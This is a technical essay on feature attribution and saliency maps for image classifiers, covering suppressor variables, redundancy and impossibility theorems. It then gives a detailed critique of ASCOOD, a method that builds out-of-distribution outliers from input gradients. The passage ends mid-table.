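A classifier can depend heavily on an input that has no association with the label. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, raised the problem for brain imaging, where researchers want to interpret a model's weights in terms of brain processes. Wilming and colleagues use a version with two inputs. The label z is either −1 or 1, and η is noise unrelated to it:

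x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η

On its own, x₂ predicts the label no better than chance. But the noise in x₁ is the same noise, so subtracting one from the other recovers the label exactly:

x₁ − x₂ = z + η − η = z

The best linear model therefore gives x₂ a weight of −1, equal in magnitude to the weight of x₁. Statisticians call an input like x₂ a suppressor variable, because it improves predictions by removing noise from another input.

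In a photograph, x₁ might be the brightness of a pixel on the bird, which depends on both the plumage and the light, and x₂ the brightness of a background pixel, which depends only on the light. A classifier can subtract x₂ from x₁ to tell pale plumage from dark. Its saliency map would then highlight the background as strongly as the bird. The classifier has learned to correct for the light, but a reader could easily conclude that it had learned a spurious correlation. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues name lighting, weather and objects that block the view as possible suppressors in images.

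Whether the classifier "uses" the background pixel depends on what changes. If the sun comes out and the light adds 0.3 to both pixels, the output stays the same. If someone edits the image to raise only the background pixel by 0.3, the output falls by 0.3. The gradient correctly predicts the effect of the edit, but it doesn't show that the light in the scene has no effect on the output.

The noise need not be identical in the two inputs. Wilming and colleagues also work out the case where it has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The weights of the best linear classifier then have the ratio

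w₂ / w₁ = −c · s₁ / s₂

With s₁² = 0.8, s₂² = 0.5 and c = 0.8, the ratio is −1.01. A classifier that uses only x₁ is then right 87% of the time, and one that also uses x₂ is right 97%. If the noise in x₁ is larger relative to that in x₂, the suppressor can get more than twice the weight of the informative input. A method that keeps only the highest-scoring inputs would then select the suppressor first.

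The raw gradient, integrated gradients and SHAP all give the suppressor a nonzero score in this model. So does LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs around one input. Removing x₂ does not show that it is a suppressor either, because the noise in x₁ remains and the predictions get worse.

Some methods do give it a score of zero, and they do so by using the statistics of the training data. The pattern method, from the 2014 paper, scores each input by its covariance with the model's output:

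a_j = Cov(x_j, f(x))

In the simple example, f(x) = z, so x₁ scores Cov(z + η, z) = 1 and x₂ scores Cov(η, z) = 0. These scores describe the model and its data as a whole rather than a single image, but later variants extend the method to nonlinear models and individual predictions.

One can object that testing each input separately for association with the label is too narrow. Suppose x₁ is 0.3. The noise is then −0.7 if the label is 1 and 1.3 if the label is −1, and reading x₂ settles which it is. So x₂ alone gives no information about the label, but in combination with x₁ it is decisive. The objection is stronger if the label is 1 exactly when one of two pixels is bright and the other dark, with all four combinations equally common. Neither pixel is associated with the label, so neither could be given credit under the test, although together they determine the label. Wilming and colleagues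 acknowledge that they studied linear data with a definition that considers inputs one at a time, and they leave interactions to future work. Their example proves that a high score does not imply association, but not that the score was undeserved.

Experiments suggest that the problem is common but not uniform. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) tested popular methods on artificial data where the associated inputs were known, and many did poorly. *GECOBench* tests explanations of classifiers that sort texts by gender. In one training setup, integrated gradients and a gradient-based form of SHAP did well compared with random scores, but less well than a variant of the pattern method.

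### Redundant pixels

Redundancy produces the opposite error, because removing an input has no effect when another can take its place. The function min(1, x₁ + x₂) is saturated at (1, 1), so removing either input leaves the output at 1, although removing both lowers it to 0. Ranking inputs by the effect of removing each one individually would therefore put x₁ and x₂ at the bottom, level with inputs that the function ignores. Photographs contain a lot of redundancy, since neighbouring pixels often have nearly the same colour and a bird may be recognisable from its head or wings alone.

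No list of scores for single pixels can describe this case fully. Suppose we predict the effect of removing inputs by adding their scores, s₁ and s₂. Removing either input alone has no effect, so both scores should be 0, but removing both has an effect of 1, so the scores should sum to 1. Setting each score to 1/3 minimizes the largest error, and every prediction is then wrong by 1/3. With d interchangeable inputs, the smallest possible worst error is (d − 1)/(2d − 1), which approaches one half as d grows.

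A score for the pair solves the problem, because x₁ and x₂ each get 0 and the two together get 1. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) develops this idea and proves that a single group of correlated features is enough to make attribution to individual features fail, even for very simple functions, and that attribution to groups can succeed. Choosing the groups is then difficult, since d inputs have 2^d − 1 possible groups.

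Redundancy also makes a pixel's importance depend on which of several equally good models one happens to train. If x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training image, the models f = x₁ and f = x₂ make identical predictions on the training data. A faithful ranking must put x₁ first for one model and x₂ first for the other, so a ranking that stays the same when retraining switches between them must be wrong about at least one. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves more generally that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that they rise and fall together. A complete ranking puts every pair of features in order, so one way to avoid this conflict is to leave interchangeable features tied.

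For a method that damages pixels, rating the bird's head and wings as equally important is more useful than arbitrarily ranking one above the other. If the method damages only the head because this particular network relies on it, the bird may still be identifiable from its wings.

### The impossibility theorem

Suppressors and redundant pixels are specific cases. Bilodeau and colleagues proved more broadly, in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024), that a large class of contribution scores can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves near an input. Their argument has four premises.

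The attribution method must be complete, as integrated gradients is. With several baselines, this means the scores must add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its average output for the baselines.

The method must also be linear. This matters for models that are sums of separate functions of single pixels, f(x) = f_1(x_1) + … + f_d(x_d). Each pixel must then get the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. For such models, completeness and linearity together leave no freedom with a single baseline:

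φ_j = f_j(x_j) − f_j(x′_j)

Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both conditions. The formula contains the function's value at two points and nothing about its slope at either.

The possible models must be varied enough that a model's behaviour near the image can change while its values at the image and the baseline stay fixed. Neural networks meet this condition easily. Finally, the baseline must lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.

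Suppose the question is whether raising a pixel from 0.8 to 0.9 would raise or lower the logit. Two functions of that pixel are enough to show the problem:

| | min(x, 1 − x) | x / 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Output at the baseline, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output at the image, 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Integrated gradients or SHAP score | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Output at 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.225 |
| Raw gradient at 0.8 | −1 | 0.25 |

The score is 0.2 in both cases, but the output falls in one and rises in the other. Adding functions of other pixels to the model does not separate the two cases, because linearity keeps this pixel's score at 0.2. One can also make a rising function and a falling function share any other score by changing their values at the baseline.

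Now consider any rule for guessing the answer from the scores. If the rule guesses "rise" with probability q when it sees these scores, it is right with probability q for the rising model and 1 − q for the falling one. In the worst case, therefore,

P("rise" if it rises) + P("fall" if it falls) ≤ 1

Guessing with a weighted coin, without using the scores, achieves a total of exactly 1. Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to the search for spurious features and to algorithmic recourse, which means finding a change to the input that would change the decision.

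The scores in the table correctly give the difference from the baseline, and the error comes from using them to infer a slope. The theorem is about the worst case, so contribution scores could still be a useful guide in practice if training rarely produced networks like min(x, 1 − x). In the paper's experiments, however, all the attribution methods tested on image data performed close to random guessing.

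The theorem does not cover raw gradients, because they are not complete. This helps them distinguish the two functions in the table, whose gradients have opposite signs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the raw gradient gives the right answer for small enough changes, but how small depends on the model. For the rapidly oscillating function x + 0.01 · sin(1000x), even one of the 255 steps between black and white is too large. At a point where the slope is −9, brightening the pixel by one step raises the output by about 0.011 instead of lowering it.

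The theorem does not cover SmoothGrad either, because its averaged derivatives do not add up to a difference between two outputs. SmoothGrad can still fail, however, because its averaging removes the oscillation. It can therefore give this function almost the same score as the plain function x, even at points where their slopes have opposite signs.

The paper's advice is to state the task concretely and then query the model directly. To find out whether brightening a region by 0.1 raises the logit, one can brighten it by 0.1 and run the classifier. This is a clear way forward, although *Sum-of-Parts* criticises the work for offering none. In the paper's experiments, repeated queries could outperform more complex attribution methods. The drawback is the number of runs. Changing the values of a 224 by 224 colour image one at a time takes 150,528 runs, while changing it in blocks of 16 by 16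 pixels takes 196. When the task concerns small changes, the raw gradient takes far less computation.

### A correct answer to a narrower question

Much of the criticism of saliency maps does not undermine the raw gradient's original meaning, which is the effect of small changes to the input. The gradient measures this effect correctly even for suppressors, because changing x₂ in the function x₁ − x₂ changes the output. Sensitivity is a property of the function, so measuring it does not require the labels.

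For some purposes this is also the right question. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues compare a regulator who wants to know whether a protected attribute such as sex unduly affects hiring decisions, a physician who wants to know whether a model relies on biologically irrelevant features, and a developer who wants to remove unused inputs. The developer should count a suppressor as important, because the model gets worse without it. The regulator needs to know more, because giving weight to sex can remove its influence from another input.

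This defence does not cover every use of the maps. Chaszczewicz (2023) describes a missing link between the technical problem an explanation method solves and the decisions people hope to base on it (*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*). A doctor looking at a map over a scan wants to know whether the model's diagnosis rests on signs of disease, and the map's derivatives do not settle that. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue that developers should say which conclusions a method's scores support before recommending it for a purpose.

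ASCOOD uses the gradient to choose both which pixels to perturb and the direction in which to change them, but these choices depend on different kinds of importance. The pixels should be those that carry the invariant feature, which has a stable association with the label. The direction comes from the sign of the derivative, which describes the network's sensitivity to each pixel. The gradient reliably gives the direction as long as the step is small, but it can select the right pixels only if the network's sensitivity happens to be concentrated on the object.

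## Perturbing the object while keeping the background

ASCOOD makes an outlier from a training image by adding part of the image's own gradient to it, then penalises the classifier for a confident prediction on the result. In a photo of a bird on a lake, the aim is to destroy the bird and keep the lake without needing an outline of the bird. On the spurious Waterbirds test, where the OOD images are scenes without birds, this method gave an FPR@95 of 11.37%, compared with 60.41% for a plain classifier. But ASCOOD includes several ways of making outliers, and only four of its seven headline results come from adding the gradient.

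### From gradient to outlier

*Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* begins with an imaginary oracle that marks exactly which pixels carry the invariant feature. With its help, one could split an image into x_inv and e, scramble x_inv and put the two parts back together. ASCOOD has no oracle, so it uses the input gradient instead. For a training image x with true class c, it takes three steps:

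1. Compute G = ∂z_c/∂x with the network's current weights.
2. Rank the values of G by size, ignoring their signs. Keep the largest p_inv percent, signs included, and set the rest to zero. The result is G_inv.
3. Multiply by the step size and add the result to the image: x′ = x + α · G_inv.

The weights change during training, so the same photograph produces different outliers at different stages. In a 224 by 224 colour image, keeping 10% of the values means keeping 15,053 of 150,528. The formula treats each colour value separately, so it can change a pixel's red value without changing its blue value.

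The table below shows the calculation for an "image" of ten values, with a kept share of 20% and a step size of 1. Suppose positions 4 and 5 lie on the bird and the rest on the background.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| G | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.05 | −0.40 | 0.30 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
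| G_inv | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.40 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x′ | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The background is unchanged, while the contrast between the two bird values has reversed. To first order, the true-class logit rises by

α · Σ_j (G_inv,j)² = 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25

Adding all ten gradient values would raise it by 0.256, so masking loses very little of the increase. At this step size, the mask also makes little difference to the background, since no background value would have moved by more than 0.05 without it. The mask matters more when the step is large. With α = 10, the unmasked gradient would change position 3 from mid-grey to white.

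A large step also takes the bird values far outside the range of a real image. At α = 10, position 4 would go from 0.6 to −3.4, and the formula does not clip it. The first-order estimate of the logit's rise is unreliable at that distance. ASCOOD therefore needs a step large enough to ruin the object but small enough that the classifier still gives the class a high score, and it is hard to meet both requirements.

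### Choosing the step size

*Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection* (Regmi, 2024), an earlier version of the same paper, lists the settings for each dataset. On Waterbirds, α falls linearly from 300 to 30 over 30 training epochs, reaching about 165 halfway through.

The step size decreases during training because the gradient comes from a network that is still learning. Early on, the gradient's largest values may not lie on the bird, and a small step could leave the image looking much as it did before. The loss would then train the network to make an uncertain prediction for a good picture of a bird. A large step makes the result more likely to be an outlier. Later, when the gradient is more reliable, a smaller step can produce outliers that are closer to the training images and harder to tell from them.

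Regmi illustrates this with two-dimensional plots of the network's features. The outliers form a cluster well away from the training images when α is large, and largely overlap with them when it is very small. Both extremes worsen detection on Waterbirds. FPR@95 on the empty scenes was 17.92% with α fixed at 300 and 35.73% with α fixed at 10, compared with 11.37% for the falling schedule.

The benefit does not extend to every dataset. On CelebA, lowering α from 50 to 30 gave 46.61%, while keeping it at 30 gave 47.99%. The spread between runs changed more noticeably, falling from about 7.5 points to 0.6. The schedule brought no gain in the fine-grained or conventional experiments.

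These results show that the schedule helps on Waterbirds, but not why. Each pixel changes by α times its gradient, so if gradients grow during training, a falling α would also keep the changes from growing too. That would be useful even if the gradient pointed to the bird from the start.

For the same reason, step sizes are hard to compare between datasets. Aircraft and Car use α = 0.1, which is 3,000 times smaller than the initial value of 300 on Waterbirds. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one of the 255 steps between black and white is about 0.004. Moving a pixel by that much takes a gradient value of 0.000013 with α = 300, and 0.039 with α = 0.1. (Another passage in the supplement gives α = 1 for Aircraft and Car, which would lower the requirement to 0.0039.) Unless the gradients are large, the aircraft in the outlier would look intact to a person, and it would be misleading to say that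 the invariant feature had gone. The outliers could still be useful as slightly altered aircraft that the classifier should not be too sure about.

### The training loss

ASCOOD trains on each image and its outlier together:

L = −log p_y(x) + λ · KL(p(x′) ‖ U)

The first term and the weight λ work as in outlier exposure. The second term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the prediction for the outlier and the uniform distribution U:

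KL(p′ ‖ U) = Σ_k p′_k · log p′_k + log C

Here p′ is short for p(x′) and C is the number of classes. With two classes, the penalty is 0 for a fifty-fifty prediction, 0.33 for an 88% to 12% prediction, and at most 0.69.

The two terms can interfere with each other. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* compares their derivatives with respect to the logit of class k, which are p_k − y_k for the training image, where y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, and p′_k − 1/C for the outlier. If there are two classes and the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 99% on both images, the derivatives have magnitudes of 0.01 and 0.49, so the outlier has far more influence on the next update. If the probability is 70% on both, the magnitudes are 0.30 and 0.20, and the training image has more influence. According to the paper, the training image should dominate, because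 the quality of the outliers depends on how well the network has learned the classes. The paper therefore looks for a way to keep the network from becoming overconfident.

There is a mistake in this derivation. The expression p′_k − 1/C is the derivative of the penalty in ordinary outlier exposure, H(U, p′), in which the uniform distribution is the target. The derivative of the penalty as printed is

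p′_k · (log p′_k − Σ_l p′_l · log p′_l)

For an outlier that gets 99.9% for one of two classes, this slope is 0.007 instead of 0.499. The printed penalty therefore has almost no slope when the prediction is most overconfident and most needs correcting. The argument about balance holds only for the other form. Limiting overconfidence could still help in either case, since it would keep the printed penalty in a range where it has some effect.

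### Standardised features

ASCOOD limits overconfidence by rescaling the features before they reach the final layer. If h is the list of m features for one image, with mean μ_h and standard deviation σ_h, the standardised features are

h̃ = σ · (h − μ_h) / σ_h

with σ = 0.5 on every dataset. Take the three features (1, 2, 6). Their mean is 3 and their standard deviation is 2.65, so they become (−0.38, −0.19, 0.57). The features (2, 4, 12) give exactly the same result. In general, the length of the standardised list is always σ · √(m − 1), whatever the image.

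Standardising the features removes one easy way for the network to raise its confidence, which is to make all the features larger. The network has to change their proportions or the weights of the final layer instead. Confidence still has no fixed upper limit, because those weights can grow.

The table below compares three versions on Aircraft and Car to separate the effect of standardisation from that of the outliers. All three use gradient addition and the same penalty. Each cell shows FPR@95 followed by AUROC, both in percent.

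| Features | Aircraft | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 55.21 / 88.73 | 54.89 / 90.21 |
| Divided by their length | 54.30 / 85.70 | 51.86 / 89.70 |
| Standardised | 47.94 / 89.75 | 40.76 / 91.86 |

On Car, standardisation lowers FPR@95 by 14 points with no change in how the outliers are made. A plain classifier scored by its largest softmax probability has an FPR@95 of 58.17%, only about three points worse than ASCOOD without standardisation. Most of the gain in AUROC comes before standardisation is added. AUROC rises from 87.12% for the plain classifier to 90.21% with outliers, and standardisation adds 1.65 points. Part of the first increase may come from ASCOOD's different way of scoring images.

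Both σ and the penalty weight λ need to be chosen carefully. On Waterbirds, Regmi found an FPR@95 of 34.01% with σ = 0.1 and 51.75% with σ = 2.5, and results with σ = 2.5 varied by more than 30 points between runs. On Car, λ = 1 gave the AUROC of 91.86% in the table, while λ = 10 reduced detection to chance, with an AUROC of 50%.

### Shuffling the selected pixels

Another version of ASCOOD rearranges the selected pixels instead of adding anything to them:

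x′ = ψ(shuffle(x_inv), e)

The colours stay the same but their arrangement changes, so a bird's bill and eye turn into scattered dots. Rearranging the colours needs no step size, does not use the gradient's direction, and keeps the pixel values within their normal range.

Shuffling moves whole pixels, so the method needs one score per pixel instead of one per colour. Regmi sums exp(G) over the three colours and selects the pixels with the highest totals. This selection differs from the one used for gradient addition because the exponential treats positive and negative gradients differently. A strongly negative gradient gives a number close to zero, while a gradient of zero gives 1, so a pixel with large negative gradients ranks below one that has no effect on the logit.

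In the ten-value example, the two largest gradients by absolute value are −0.40 and 0.30, both on the bird. Ranking by exp(G) selects 0.30 and 0.05 instead, so shuffling would swap the bird value at position 5 with the background value at position 3 and leave the bird value whose gradient is −0.40 in place. In a photograph, ranking by exp(G) could miss parts of an object that the network recognises by their darkness, because brightening those parts would lower the logit.

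### Which recipe produced which result

The settings in the supplement show that the best results come from four different kinds of outlier:

| Dataset | Outliers | Share of pixels or values | Step size or noise level | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Gradient addition | 10% | 300 to 30 | 0.1 |
| Aircraft | Gradient addition | 10% | 0.1 | 1 |
| Car | Gradient addition | 10% | 0.1 | 1 |
| ImageNet-100 | Gradient addition | 10% | 10 | 1 |
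| CelebA | Gaussian noise | – | 0.1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Shuffling of selected pixels | 10% | – | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Shuffling of random pixels | 20% | – | 1 |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain 32 by 32 pixel photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The later version of the paper reports the same scores on all seven datasets, so it presumably uses the same recipes.

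Random shuffling and Gaussian noise do not use a saliency map, so the results on CelebA and CIFAR-10 are evidence for training on altered images with standardised features, not for whether gradients find the object. CelebA is also one of the two datasets with a deliberate spurious correlation, the case that best fits the argument for keeping the background.

### Detection results

The next table compares ASCOOD with a plain classifier, scored by its largest softmax probability, and with whichever other method had the lowest FPR@95. Cells again give FPR@95 and AUROC, taken from *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*.

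| Dataset | Plain classifier | Closest rival | ASCOOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (spurious) | 60.41 / 77.18 | Relation: 31.71 / 88.35 | 11.37 / 97.48 |
| CelebA (spurious) | 56.00 / 82.53 | CIDER: 50.38 / 85.35 | 42.62 / 86.50 |
| Aircraft (fine-grained) | 63.79 / 80.53 | GEN: 50.81 / 86.41 | 47.94 / 89.75 |
| Car (fine-grained) | 58.17 / 87.12 | MixOE: 42.04 / 90.19 | 40.76 / 91.86 |
| ImageNet-100 (conventional) | 41.24 / 88.80 | CIDER: 31.01 / 93.54 | 23.12 / 94.02 |
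| CIFAR-100 (conventional) | 57.49 / 78.48 | RotPred: 35.57 / 88.09 | 29.90 / 91.35 |
| CIFAR-10 (conventional) | 29.94 / 91.06 | RotPred: 12.80 / 96.36 | 7.69 / 98.32 |

Relation and GEN compute scores from an already trained classifier. Relation compares an image's features with those of training images, and GEN uses only the predicted probabilities. The other methods change how the classifier is trained. CIDER spreads the classes apart in feature space, RotPred also trains the network to predict how far an image has been rotated, and MixOE blends training images with outliers from another dataset.

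ASCOOD's advantage is by far the largest on Waterbirds, where it accepts about one empty scene in nine, while Relation accepts nearly one in three. Outlier exposure with car photographs also does much worse than ASCOOD, accepting 33.26% of the empty scenes, with an AUROC of 92.63%. The spread between ASCOOD's runs is only 0.42 points, so chance is unlikely to explain its advantage. A comparison table in the earlier version gives ASCOOD 12.23% and 97.40% on the same test, but the difference is too small to matter.

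The result on CelebA is weaker. The spurious OOD images there are bald men, who have the environmental feature (being male) but no hair to classify. ASCOOD still accepts 42.62% of them as in-distribution, and its AUROC is only about one point above CIDER's, a gap roughly equal to the spread between runs.

On Aircraft, ASCOOD beats GEN by 2.9 points in FPR@95, but each method varies by more than five points between runs. Its lead in AUROC is clearer, at about three points over RMDS, the next-best method on that measure. On Car, MixOE comes within 1.3 points of ASCOOD in FPR@95, but it needs a separate collection of scene photographs for training.

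The ImageNet-100 figures are averages over three test collections, and ASCOOD is not the best method on all three. SCALE, another score for trained classifiers, has a lower FPR@95 on wildlife photographs (12.91% against 18.11%), as does CIDER on textures (21.84% against 25.20%). Dream-OOD, which produces outliers with an image-generating diffusion model, averages 35.96%. ASCOOD has a lower average without using a generator, and its outliers take far less computation to produce. But each training step needs an extra gradient for the image and a full pass through the network for the outlier, which probably more than doubles the computation needed for training.

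### How fair the comparison is

ASCOOD trains the classifier, but a separate score is needed to tell familiar images from OOD ones, and Regmi chose different scores for different datasets. Regmi used ODIN for Waterbirds and CelebA, SCALE for the CIFAR datasets, NNGuide for Aircraft, Relation for Car, and an energy score computed from the logits for ImageNet-100. ODIN slightly changes each test image to raise the classifier's highest probability, then uses that probability as the score.

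This makes it harder to say how much of the gain comes from training. With a plain classifier, ODIN's FPR@95 is 100% on both Waterbirds and CelebA. For ASCOOD, Regmi tried seven sizes of change to the test image on the spurious datasets, while the standard benchmark tries two. The comparison is cleaner on CIFAR-10, where a score based on the largest softmax probability gives ASCOOD an FPR@95 of 9.24%, against 29.94% for the plain classifier. Switching to SCALE lowers ASCOOD's figure by only another 1.55 points, so most of the improvement on that dataset comes from training.

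Regmi's claim that ASCOOD needs no external data is true of the training images, but the score's settings come from a validation set of OOD images, following the benchmark's usual procedure. Someone with no OOD images would have to choose those settings another way. The recipe used for the headline results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CelebA also has the best test results in the supplement's comparisons. If those results guided the choice of recipe, the headline numbers may somewhat overstate the method's performance.

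ASCOOD hardly changes classification accuracy. Its accuracy is within 0.7 points of the plain classifier's on five datasets, including Waterbirds (93.59% against 93.72%) and CIFAR-100 (76.63% against 77.25%), and slightly higher on Car (94.20% against 92.73%) and Aircraft (89.61% against 87.85%). However, these are overall accuracies, and a classifier can have a high average on Waterbirds while misclassifying many birds on mismatched backgrounds, so we can't tell from them whether ASCOOD helps with waterbirds on land.

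### Other ways to alter the object or the background

Several other methods separate the object from the background and train on altered images. They differ in how they find the region to alter, what they put there, and what they train the classifier to do with the result.

Kirby finds the object with a class activation map, a coarse map that Grad-CAM generalises. It erases the high-scoring region and fills the gap by inpainting, which extends the surrounding image into the gap. If the photo shows a bird on a lake, the result should look like an empty lake, whereas ASCOOD leaves a distorted bird. Kirby trains a small network to reject unfamiliar images, using the inpainted images as stand-ins for OOD inputs.

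BackMix also uses class activation maps, but it keeps the estimated object and replaces patches of the surroundings with background from other images. The mixed image keeps the original label. A waterbird might then be partly surrounded by forest, which weakens the link between water and the label.

*Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* names both methods as related work and claims that adding the gradient is better than merely removing invariant features, because it also makes the outliers challenging. The paper lists more than 30 baselines, but neither method is among them, so its evidence for this claim comes from its comparisons with shuffling and subtraction.

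Chang and colleagues (2021) use human annotations, such as a box around the object, instead of saliency maps to make two kinds of image. A counterfactual image has new content inside the box, and the classifier should no longer give it the original label. The classifier should keep that label for a factual image, which has the same object on a different background. Annotation avoids the risk that a biased network's saliency map will highlight the wrong region, but someone has to draw the boxes, and a box around a bird also includes some of the background.

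MaskTune (2022) starts with a classifier trained in the usual way. It uses a saliency map to find the image regions the classifier relies on most, masks them, and trains the classifier for one more pass through the data with the original labels. This is meant to make the classifier find other evidence for the class.

| Method | What locates the region | What changes | What training asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
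| ASCOOD, gradient addition | Input gradient | Gradient values alter the object | An uncertain prediction |
| Kirby | Class activation map | Inpainting replaces the object | Rejection as unfamiliar |
| BackMix | Class activation map | Other backgrounds replace the surroundings | The original label |
| Chang and colleagues, counterfactual | Human annotation | New content replaces the object | Not the original label |
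| Chang and colleagues, factual | Human annotation | New content replaces the background | The original label |
| MaskTune | Saliency map | A mask hides the highest-scoring region | The original label |

ASCOOD assumes that a saliency map highlights the object, while MaskTune assumes that it highlights something spurious, such as the background. Suppose the map for a waterbird highlights the water. MaskTune hides the water and trains the classifier to recognise the bird, as intended, but ASCOOD distorts the water and trains the classifier to be uncertain about an intact bird. If the map highlights the bird instead, ASCOOD distorts the bird and correctly trains the classifier to be uncertain when only the water is intact, but MaskTune hides the bird and trains the classifier to predict "waterbird" from little more than water.

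The network's own gradient is therefore least reliable for ASCOOD when the spurious correlation is strongest, because that is when the network is most likely to depend on the background. ASCOOD's good result on Waterbirds suggests that this did not ruin the method there. The networks in that experiment had already learned features from ImageNet that could help them recognize birds, and about a tenth of the birds appeared on the wrong background, so the background alone was not enough to classify every training image. A dataset in which every waterbird appeared on water would be a harder test.

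SPROD, which Zohrabi and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids the problem by working with the features of an already trained network instead of changing the images. It averages the features of each class to get a prototype, then classifies the training images by their nearest prototype. Misclassified images form separate groups, which on Waterbirds would tend to be waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. SPROD makes a prototype for each group, reassigns each image to the nearest prototype of its class, and recomputes the averages. A new image counts as OOD if it is far from all the prototypes.

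SPROD doesn't need outliers for training or OOD images for tuning. On average, it beats the second-best method by 4.7% in AUROC and 9.3% in FPR@95 on datasets that include Waterbirds and CelebA. Zohrabi and colleagues compare it with 11 other methods that leave training unchanged, but not with ASCOOD. Their main experiments also use ResNet-50, a larger network than the ResNet-18 that Regmi uses on Waterbirds, so the published figures don't show whether SPROD or ASCOOD is better.

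## Adding the gradient compared with subtracting it

ASCOOD makes an outlier by adding the gradient to a training image. Subtracting it would change the same pixels by the same amounts, but a small subtraction lowers the logit of the true class, while a small addition raises it. In Regmi's experiments on aircraft and cars, adding the gradient produced more useful outliers than subtracting it. The proposed explanation is that a classifier learns more from outliers that still score highly for their original class. That is plausible, but a larger addition might not raise the logit, and the published results do not show whether the logit rose.

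### What a step does to the logit

Near an image x, the change in the logit is roughly the sum of each pixel value's change times its derivative. Adding αG changes pixel value j by αG_j, so

z(x + αG) − z(x) ≈ Σ_j G_j · αG_j = α‖G‖²

where ‖G‖² is the sum of the squared derivatives. Squares are never negative, so every pixel value either pushes the logit up or leaves it alone. Subtraction reverses every change and lowers the logit by α‖G‖². Random noise has no such effect on average, because about half of its changes go the wrong way.

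The approximation assumes that the gradient stays the same along the way. The exact change is

z(x + αG) − z(x) = ∫₀^α G · ∇z(x + tG) dt

so the logit keeps rising for as long as the gradient along the route still points broadly in the direction of G. In a network whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs, the gradient is constant until some unit switches on or off. The first-order result is exact up to that point and can fail anywhere beyond it.

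A function with a peak shows the failure:

z = 2x₁ − x₁² + 0.2x₂

Let x₁ be a pixel value on the bird and x₂ a pixel value on the background. At x₁ = 0.5 the gradient G is (1, 0.2), so ‖G‖² = 1.04. Adding αG changes z by exactly 1.04α − α², and subtracting it changes z by exactly −1.04α − α².

| α | First-order estimate for addition | Exact change, addition | Exact change, subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
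| 0.1 | +0.104 | +0.094 | −0.114 |
| 0.52 | +0.541 | +0.270 | −0.811 |
| 1.04 | +1.082 | 0 | −2.163 |
| 2 | +2.080 | −1.920 | −6.080 |

Adding the gradient raises z most at α = 0.52 and takes z below its starting value once α passes 1.04. Subtracting it lowers z at every step size, but only because this function curves downwards. Subtraction can raise z when the function curves upwards. For z = x² at x = 0.5, the gradient is 1, so subtracting it with α = 2 takes x to −1.5 and raises z from 0.25 to 2.25.

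ASCOOD's step is meant to ruin the object and still raise the logit. Ruining the object usually takes a large α, but only a small α is guaranteed to raise the logit. A single step can do both in the example, where α = 0.5 takes x₁ from mid-grey to white and still raises z by 0.27. One has to measure whether this is also possible in a real network.

Clipping the pixel values can also change whether z rises or falls. With α = 2, x₁ ends up at 2.5, far outside the range from 0 to 1. If x₂ starts at 0.5 and we clip both values to that range, they become 1 and 0.9, and z rises by 0.33 instead of falling by 1.92. Even after clipping, no pixel value has moved against the sign of its derivative, so to first order clipping can shrink the rise in z but not reverse it. Clipping prevents the fall in this example because z happens to peak at x₁ = 1, where the pixel is white. ASCOOD does not clip its outliers.

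### A higher logit without a higher probability

Softmax probabilities depend on the differences between logits, so a class's probability can fall even when its logit rises, if another logit rises more. Suppose the "waterbird" logit is 2 with gradient (1, 0.2), the "landbird" logit is 0 with gradient (2, 0), and both are linear in the input. Adding 0.1 times the waterbird gradient to the input raises the waterbird logit by 0.104 and the landbird logit by 0.2. The probability of "waterbird" falls from 88.1% to 87.0%.

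With two classes, the probability of class c rises to first order only if

‖G_c‖² > G_c · G_other

This can fail only if the other class's gradient is longer and points in a similar direction. Similar classes may well have similar gradients, since a pixel that makes an image look more like one airliner could also make it look more like another.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2021), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, took this much further. Add the same function g(x) to every logit:

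z′_k(x) = z_k(x) + g(x)

The factor exp(g(x)) then appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax and cancels, so every probability stays the same for every image. But the gradient of each logit becomes G_k + ∇g, and g can be any differentiable function. If g = 3x₂, the waterbird gradient above changes from (1, 0.2) to (1, 3.2), so the background pixel now ranks first. ASCOOD would then perturb the background, even though the classifier's predictions had not changed.

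Ordinary training does not directly prevent this, because the classification loss depends only on the probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore asked why logit gradients look structured in practice. They suggested that the logits also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like, and found that the gradients became more structured when training improved this hidden model.

The gradient of the probability is immune to the problem, because the shared part cancels:

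∇p_c = p_c · (1 − p_c) · (G_c − Ḡ)

Here Ḡ is the average gradient of the other logits, weighted by their probabilities. Regmi tried both gradients in ASCOOD. The table gives FPR@95 and AUROC in percent for fine-grained OOD inputs.

| Kept share | Aircraft, logit | Aircraft, probability | Car, logit | Car, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
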